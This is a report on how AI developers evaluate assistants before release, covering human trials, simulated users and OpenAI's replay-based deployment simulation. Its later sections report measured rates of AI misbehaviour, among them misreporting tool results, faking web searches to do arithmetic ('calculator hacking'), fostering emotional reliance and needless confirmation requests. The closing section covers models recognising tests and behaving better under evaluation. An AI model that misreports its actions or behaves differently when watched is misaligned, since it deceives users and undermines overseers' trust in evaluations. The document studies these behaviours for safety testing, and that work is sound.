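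The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five entries included the diagnosis that the person reported getting from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. The versions that followed standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the deployer may not need to write the questions, as long as it instructs the model to ask some.

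In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) had a more specialised Google system interview real patients before urgent-care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, though the study had no comparison group.

Both studies scored the AI's diagnoses rather than what people concluded from them, so they do not show whether newer systems reduce the second loss. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They randomly gave 802 US adults either an agent that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment or a chatbot with minimal instructions, both using the same model. In surveys afterwards, 73.8% of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the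 others, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. But people can feel prepared and still have misunderstood their condition.

Newer models can still do badly when they have to gather the facts themselves. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had models diagnose published cases by questioning a simulated patient. The most accurate model, GLM 5.3 Flash, reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford study, so this figure may not hold for real patients.

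Tests without people can also make a model look worse than it is. One study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) point out that the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both this exam format and messages written as a patient might write them, and argue that the format itself drives such failures.

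### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Emotional attachment to an assistant takes longer than a single conversation to develop. After noticing early signs of attachment in GPT-4o's testers, OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o was already public by then, but a deployer could run the same kind of trial before a launch.

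The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three forms of the assistant with three kinds of task:

- The assistant communicated by text, in a neutral and professional voice, or in a more expressive and engaging voice.
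- Participants discussed a set personal topic each day, discussed a set impersonal topic, or chose their own topics.

Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum the study required. The average therefore mostly reflects the study's rules and would be useless for forecasting how long customers will talk. The differences between groups are more informative. People who used the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who used text, and people who chose their own topics spent longer than people who were given topics. One participant averaged almost 28 minutes.

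People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so the trial does not show that longer use caused these problems. Those with less social contact at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Loneliness fell a little across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the change could have come from something else, such as the season.

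### The trial compared with real traffic

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published an analysis of real use alongside the trial. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for up to three months.

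The two methods gave different results for voice. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 real conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. The results probably differed because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, whereas in the trial the researchers chose for them.

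A company that wants to know whether voice makes people more emotional should rely on the trial, because random assignment separates the effect of voice from differences in who chooses it. But to forecast what voice conversations will contain after launch, the company needs to account for who will choose voice. If OpenAI had based such a forecast on the trial alone, it would have expected far too few emotional conversations by voice. A trial meant for forecasting could include another group that is free to switch between text and voice.

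Both methods found that a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. Most of the heavy voice users rarely or never showed any given sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. A trial can easily miss such people. If one user in a thousand becomes strongly attached, a trial with 981 participants has a 37% chance of including none of them. More than 60% of the recruits didn't complete this trial, and those who stayed for the month may differ from ordinary users.

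### Tasks that people did not choose

People who receive a task from a researcher may not behave like people who choose their own. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they expected the assigned topics and voices to reduce emotional use, because most people who use a chatbot that way do so by choice.

The Oxford study cannot show what share of people will ask an assistant about a headache, because the researchers told participants to. But a deployer can estimate that share from usage logs or surveys and still use the study to estimate the failure rate. Testing the models alone would have missed most of the failures, which arose from what participants left out and how they interpreted the replies.

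Giving participants a set task could also distort the failure rate. The Oxford participants had to pick out the symptoms from a page of text, whereas someone with gallstones knows where the pain is. However, Breda and colleagues' results suggest that people also leave out details when they describe their own illnesses, because the agent in that study was less accurate when it let users decide what to mention. This supports using set tasks to find failures of interaction, although the exact rates may not carry over to real use.

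Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic tests once models do well on them. To learn about the mix of uses, a deployer has to let people choose their own tasks, and even small instructions can influence what they choose. NIST gave its ordinary testers a "Free Play" session before each assigned task, but told them to use it to learn about a topic, which probably discouraged them from chatting or asking for personal advice.

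The MIT and OpenAI trial came closer to ordinary use by letting a third of its participants choose their own topics. Among them, heavier users devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk. A similar trial before the launch of Bing's chatbot might have alerted Microsoft that people would use it for social entertainment. But even the participants who chose their own topics had to talk to ChatGPT every day, whereas ordinary users can ignore an assistant for a week or stop using it altogether.

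A diary study avoids this requirement. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients recorded over time how they used chatbots for their own health problems. They shared their conversations, their reasons for asking, and what they had discussed with doctors. A deployer could do the same with an unreleased general assistant by giving people access, setting no minimum use, and paying them for the diary even on days when they had nothing to report. The outside red teaming of GPT-4o took almost four months, so OpenAI could have run a four-week diary study alongside it, although participants would have had to use an earlier version than the released one.

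## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Trials with recruited people take weeks, and a company cannot repeat them for every version of a model, so many developers have a second language model play the user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested maths tutors this way. A conversation with a person cost $5.33, and one with the best simulated user cost nine cents.

Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user can also respond to whatever the assistant writes. A scripted reply such as "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense if the assistant asks a different question, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out.

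### How a simulated user works

Dou and colleagues describe the method as a function with three inputs:

*next user message = model (user's information, user's style, conversation so far)*

The model playing the user gets information about the user's goal and background, such as the maths problem they are stuck on and how much of it they understand. It also gets a style to follow, such as message length, grammar and willingness to push back. The assistant under test sees only the conversation, so it has to find out what the user wants. The two models take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit.

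Most developers prompt an ordinary assistant model to play a person, but others train a model for the role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B on about 344,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. They gave it a short summary of what each person wanted and trained it to predict what that person wrote and when they ended the conversation.

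The invented example below shows how a prompted model and a person might each try to return a leaking kettle and get the money back on a card.

| Point in the conversation | Simulated customer | Plausible real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "Hello! I'd like to return the kettle from order 48213 because the lid leaks. Could you please refund my card rather than give me store credit?" | "kettle leaks" |
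| The agent needs an order number | Already provided | "dont have it. bought it in march" |
| The agent offers store credit | "I understand, thank you for checking! Would a card refund be possible instead?" | "no. i want my money back" |

An agent that is bad at finding orders could still succeed with the simulated customer, because it would never have to look for one.

### The Carnegie Mellon comparison

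The most thorough comparison of simulated and human users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses tau-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to do it. Three separate groups covered all the tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

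To compare them, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour. For each behaviour, such as politeness, the researchers compared how often the simulator and the people showed it:

*similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value)*

For example, 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained a polite expression. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. Each behaviour score averages several such comparisons.

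The fifth score, for outcomes, compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates at each level. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100. For the sixth score, people filled in a survey about the agent, and a language model rated the same conversations. The score is 100 minus the average difference between the two sets of ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale.

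The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31, and for UserLM-8B. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with each other, so they show how high a realistic simulator could score.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
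| Information pattern | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate at each difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

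People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in only 1.0%. In one task, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier, giving details only when the agent asked, while GPT-4o finished in three. In another, the agent kept opening the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, but GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to the wrong booking anyway.

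This cooperation made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. A deployer that relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would have expected about 22 failures per 100 tasks instead of 36. Tau-bench's definition of failure cannot explain the gap alone, because the program applied the same rule to people and simulators. The definition is debatable, though, since people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

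Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 scored it higher by 55% of the scale for seeming human and by 18% for overall performance, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task.

The participants were also playing a role. None had really lost a booking or bought a faulty air purifier, and all lived in the United States. Real customers are probably less patient, so the simulators may differ from them even more than these results suggest.

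### Attempts to correct the error

The size of the error varies, so a deployer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's shopping tasks. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a deployer could miss failures that mostly affect those users.

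More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. Learning to be a better assistant does not necessarily teach a model to behave like the people it assists. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, well below the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a better prompt. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get annoyed at mistakes, then tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and the model showed less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

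### Ranking assistants and predicting failures

Dou and colleagues had better results with prompts, partly because they wrote a different one for each person. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. GPT-4o extracted a profile of each user from the conversation, including details such as message length, how they gave feedback and what they already understood. A simulated user with that profile attempted the same task.

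The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, then compared the assistants' ratings in the simulated and human conversations. With profiles, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, where 1 would mean the same order. A profile of how the person interacted worked best for tutoring, while writing also required their background and preferences. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human tests.

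These profiles came from the conversations the simulator was supposed to imitate. A deployer would first need conversations with real users to build them, and the results do not show how well old profiles represent new users.

A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose three assistants fail 10%, 20% and 30% of real users but only 5%, 10% and 15% of simulated ones. The simulation ranks the assistants perfectly but halves every failure rate. It is good enough for choosing the best assistant, but not for predicting how many users that assistant will fail.

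*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found this pattern in tests of conversational search. Its simulated user's ratings ranked twelve search systems in roughly the same order as official relevance judgements did, but the simulated user's messages were much less realistic, averaging 37.5 words compared with 12.8 for people. The organisers of a research evaluation wrote the human messages to represent searchers, so messages from real search logs might differ somewhat.

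With better prompts, the simulated messages came down to the right length, 11.0 words, but still did not sound human. Given one human and one simulated message, a classifier identified the simulated one 88% of the time with the original prompt and about 85% with the best prompts. After the researchers retrained a small model on human messages, the classifier was right 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

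The difference affected the forecast. In the harder of two test sets, the human queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, the original simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the retrained one. Testing with the original simulator would therefore have missed many of the search system's failures. In the easier set, the researchers detected no such bias in any of the simulators.

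Shorter simulated messages are not always more realistic. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examines search logs in which the median query had 5.5 words. But people in WildChat averaged 113 words per message, more than the prompted simulators that *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares with them. Their average was probably that high because many pasted in text for the assistant to work on.

### What training on human conversations changes

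Simulators trained on human messages can also help developers build better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for conversations that score well. One copy was trained in conversations with a model prompted to play a user, and another with the same model after further training on WildChat. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing between replies from two assistants at each turn.

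| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against the one trained with the prompted simulator | 57.3% |

The assistant that practised with the prompted simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator tested it, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. A company that trains and tests an assistant with the same simulated user can mistake skill at handling that simulator for skill at helping people.

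In a further test on a benchmark of real users' tasks, training with a larger prompted simulator did not produce a significantly better assistant, but training with a larger WildChat simulator did. The study measured how useful the simulators were for training, not how accurately they predicted failure rates. A simulated user could be useful for training and still finish its tasks less often than real people do.

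UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, lower than many prompted models. But it had looked very realistic in Naous and colleagues' own tests. A program for detecting AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

UserLM-8B had different tasks in the two studies. WildChat users bring their own requests, and UserLM-8B learned to write like them when given a brief summary of what they wanted. To play a tau-bench customer, it had to remember a name, an order number and several conditions, and mention them at the right moments. It sometimes confused its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

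All four specialised simulators in the Carnegie Mellon study gave the agent a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. UserLM-8B conveyed 88% of the goal to the assistant when the goal had one part, but only 47% when it had seven. Such omissions can lower the success rate because the assistant cannot meet conditions that the user never mentions.

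This also casts doubt on one of Naous and colleagues' results. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, since real users are often vague. But UserLM-8B conveyed less of the required information than the GPT models did, and no people attempted the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from flaws in the simulator.

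Gul and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of simulator. They rewarded their model, UserLM-2.0, for conveying its whole goal and for evading a classifier trained to detect simulated users. When they left the classifier unchanged, the model learned to evade it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

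A conversation counted as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of its goal, ended properly, avoided basic errors and fooled at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent assistant model. Real conversations met the same criteria 80.2% of the time.

If a deployer discarded the invalid conversations, most of those left would be about simple requests, because UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time when the goal had one part and 13% of the time when it had seven. The deployer would have to generate extra conversations for complicated goals to restore the balance.

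For now, a deployer can test with both a prompted simulator and a trained one. On tau-bench, the success rate with people fell between the rates with most general-purpose simulators and those with specialised ones, though this may not hold for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In the Oxford study of medical advice, simulated patients did much better than real participants, which shows why the human check is necessary.

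### Where the tasks come from

Every simulator described so far needed someone to give it a task. Tau-bench used customer goals written for the benchmark, and Suh and colleagues took theirs from WildChat. A simulation can therefore estimate how often an assistant will fail at a given use, but it cannot predict how common each use will be. If a company simulates 1,000 conversations about tax and 1,000 about divorce, the split is equal because the company chose it, and it isn't evidence of how often people will ask about either.

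Leaving out the task does not solve this. Naous and colleagues also trained models without a stated goal, but found them less useful because researchers could not direct them. At best, such a model would start conversations with the same mix of requests as its training data. For a model trained on WildChat, that is the mix of requests people made on one free website in 2023 and 2024.

Detailed descriptions of people are not enough either. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants. In one part, they could discuss anything, and in the others they chose a topic related to their values, a controversy or their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile from an earlier study and the same instructions.

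The simulated participants ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as the real ones, but they discussed different topics and were much more alike than real people. A deployer that used them to forecast the mix of uses would have got it wrong, even with a profile of every user.

A company with an existing product can take tasks for its simulated users from usage logs, in the same proportions as in the logs. This works well when the company is making a small update and expects the same users to keep asking for the same things. The forecast of what people will ask for then comes from the logs, and the simulator only adds an estimate of how the new model will handle each task.

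Simulated conversations may still unfold differently from real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users one-line summaries of the tasks in 1,000 real conversations. These summaries did not record how a particular person would go about the task. The real users had written an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also broke tasks into different steps, revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback.

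Preparing the logs can also change the mix. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations in which someone worked on a single task for at least four turns. Gul and colleagues removed all conversations with only one user message, and this and other filtering left them with about 6% of their WildChat data. These choices make sense for studying long conversations, but a deployer that copied them would exclude the many people who ask one question and leave.

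*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding uses that are missing from the logs. GPT-5 mini plays workers across essentially all US occupations, answers an interviewer's questions about where AI could save time, and writes requests that match those answers. This gives the deployer a much longer list of uses to test, but does not show how many workers will ever make those requests.

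Developers also partly choose how long a simulated conversation lasts. A simulated user that stops when its task is done would not have reproduced the two-hour sessions people had with Bing's chatbot. Microsoft could have simulated longer conversations, but someone would first have had to suspect that real users would have them.

Simulation can still show a deployer which kinds of use its model handles worst. Those are the ones for which it is most worth measuring, with surveys and trials, how common they are.

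## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A company that already runs an assistant can test an unreleased model on real conversations instead of simulating users. It takes conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and in June 2026 it published a test of the method on its own releases. Real people wrote the messages, so the method captures how terse, vague or annoyed users actually are. If the company picks the conversations at random, they also have the same mix of uses as its recent traffic.

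### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The company samples user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. For each one it keeps the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and removes everything later.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
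3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. The company adds any new kinds to the list and freezes the instructions for the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After the release, the company runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

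Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a cover letter, got a draft, and then asked for a shorter version. The prefix contains both requests and GPT-5.2's draft. GPT-5.4 writes the shorter version, and the graders label only that reply.

The new model writes only one reply per prefix, so the simulation cannot show how the user would have responded to it. The simulation includes long conversations, since a session with 50 user messages has 50 chances of being selected. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the simulation could miss problems that develop after the new model has written many replies of its own. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

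They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

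The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts and the later measurements share these gaps, so comparing them cannot reveal a failure that mostly occurs in temporary chats. The comparison can also hide a grader's mistakes. If a grader misses half of all harassment before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

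### Measuring the error

Williams and colleagues express the error of a forecast as a ratio:

*error = max(r₁ ÷ r₂, r₂ ÷ r₁)*

Here r₁ is the forecast, r₂ is the rate measured after release, and "max" means the larger of the two. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast harassment in 36.5 replies per 100,000 and measured 63.4. The two ratios are 0.58 and 1.74, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.74. A forecast of 110 would have been too high by the same factor, and a perfect forecast would have an error of 1.

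If a grader flags nothing, the rate is zero and the ratio has no finite value. To avoid this, the researchers add 0.5 to each incident count and 1 to the number of replies.

They prefer a ratio to a difference because the behaviours are rare. An increase from 1.7 to 35.2 incidents per 100,000 replies is only about 0.03 percentage points, but 21 times as many incidents. This table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

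| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
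| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or making up results. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. It also predicted a slight fall in encouragement of emotional reliance, which instead rose sharply. The method therefore gave no warning of the increase, though OpenAI had reason to watch this behaviour after users became attached to GPT-4o.

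OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all three forecast releases. The correlation between forecast and measured rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are always far more common than others, so repeating the old model's rates would probably also have produced a high correlation.

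### Predicting increases and decreases

Before a launch, a company mainly wants to know whether anything will get worse. To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, which use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI relies on these tests in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine kinds of disallowed content.

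Over the three releases, the real rates of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six mistakes were on extremism. All the models passed every extremism test, so the hard prompts showed no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven, a difference that could easily be luck.

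When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts were right in 16. The simulation also covers behaviours for which OpenAI has no hard prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

These percentages cover only behaviours that turned out to change a lot, and a company can't know which those are before launch, when it has only the forecast. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those behaviours moved in the forecast direction. The other three, calculator hacking, invented facts and harassment, were forecast to fall but rose. Comparing simulations of both models, as the researchers did for the direction test, is more reliable than comparing a forecast with a measured rate, because a flaw in the simulation affects both models'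 results.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had one real success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release using conversations from GPT-5, the audit detected the behaviour. Replaying old conversations can therefore expose a fault that the old model did not have, though this was an easy case because the behaviour was common in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit after the release found none. That result assumes the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

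### The preregistered test

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study of GPT-5.4, filing their forecasts and scoring method in advance so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not.

The preregistered score depends on how surprising the measured rate would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast *p* and a measured rate *r*, both written as fractions, it is:

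*score = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]*

Lower scores are better. The researchers averaged the scores over all 20 behaviours, both for the simulation and for the assumption of no change. They calculated a p-value, the probability that the simulation would do at least this well if it were no better than that assumption. They also compared the simulation with rates estimated from the hard prompts.

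| Version of the forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after the release, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The simulation never came close to that when compared with the assumption of no change. It did when compared with the hard prompts, but only in the later versions. The team made the simulation more realistic between the first two versions, then found two mistakes. One had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and the other, a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts, had made the assumption of no change look worse. Williams and colleagues corrected both, but they warn that the final result against the hard prompts does not count as confirmation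 because they had already seen the outcomes.

The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few of them decided the result. In units of one ten-thousandth, the simulation did worse than the assumption of no change by 10.0 on invented facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, and better by 9.7 on lying about tools. Over all 20 behaviours it did worse by 6.5, so without invented facts it would have done better by 3.5. The labels for invented facts are also among the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the grader for this behaviour is less precise than others. But preregistration is meant to stop researchers from dropping inconvenient categories after they see the results.

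The assumption of no change was hard to beat partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. By the simpler ratio measure, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for replacing the old model's rates. With 20 behaviours and one release, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for the simulation.

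### Where the errors came from

A forecast from replayed conversations can go wrong because people have started asking for different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference from the measured rate had to come from the environment. The original forecast had replayed conversations from GPT-5.2, so the difference between the two replays shows the effect of the changed conversations.

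The two parts multiply:

*forecast ÷ measured rate = (forecast ÷ rate in the replay of new conversations) × (rate in the replay of new conversations ÷ measured rate)*

Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is 30 per 100,000, the replay of new conversations gives 20, and the measured rate is 40. Then 30 ÷ 40 = (30 ÷ 20) × (20 ÷ 40), or 0.75 = 1.5 × 0.5. Using old conversations raised the forecast by a factor of 1.5, and the environment lowered it by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33, a smaller error than either one alone.

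Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different results in a replay than it did originally. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so the simulation's large error on this behaviour is unsurprising.

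### How stable was people's use?

The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March. Over those two or three months, changes in the conversations altered none of the 20 failure rates by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a company that makes frequent, modest updates, but it does not show that people kept using ChatGPT in the same way. If the model rarely fails at recipes or spreadsheets, requests for recipes could have doubled and requests for spreadsheet help halved with little effect on the failure rates.

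A factor of 2.5 is also large enough to matter. It is about the size of the error in the invented example where personal advice grew from 1% to 10% of conversations.

The two samples differ both in what people wanted and in how the model replied. The older prefixes include GPT-5.2's replies, and people's later messages respond to them. If GPT-5.4 answers more fully, its users may ask fewer follow-up questions, even if they have the same problems.

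For the typical behaviour, the failure rate also varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting ChatGPT's instructions during this time, so users may not have caused the variation. Still, it suggests that companies should replay their most recent conversations, and Williams and colleagues think they should have done so themselves.

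They also warn that their results do not show what would happen after a sudden change in what a product can do. For example, a replay of conversations from just before ChatGPT's image generation improved in 2025 would have contained few of the image requests that followed, however good the simulation was. A replay also could not have predicted the anger over the removal of GPT-4o, because users could not have reacted to the removal in earlier conversations.

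Deployment simulation therefore forecasts how the new model will behave, but not how people's use of it will change. To estimate the overall failure rate, it takes the share of each use from the old product and measures how often the new model fails at that use. A company that expects one use to double can count those conversations twice, but only if it has examples of them. A company launching its first assistant has no conversations of its own to replay.

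### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can make any safety test misleading, however well the prompts match real requests.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as real or a test. It classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed ones. It correctly classed between 98.9% and 100% of standard tests, based on obvious features such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do.

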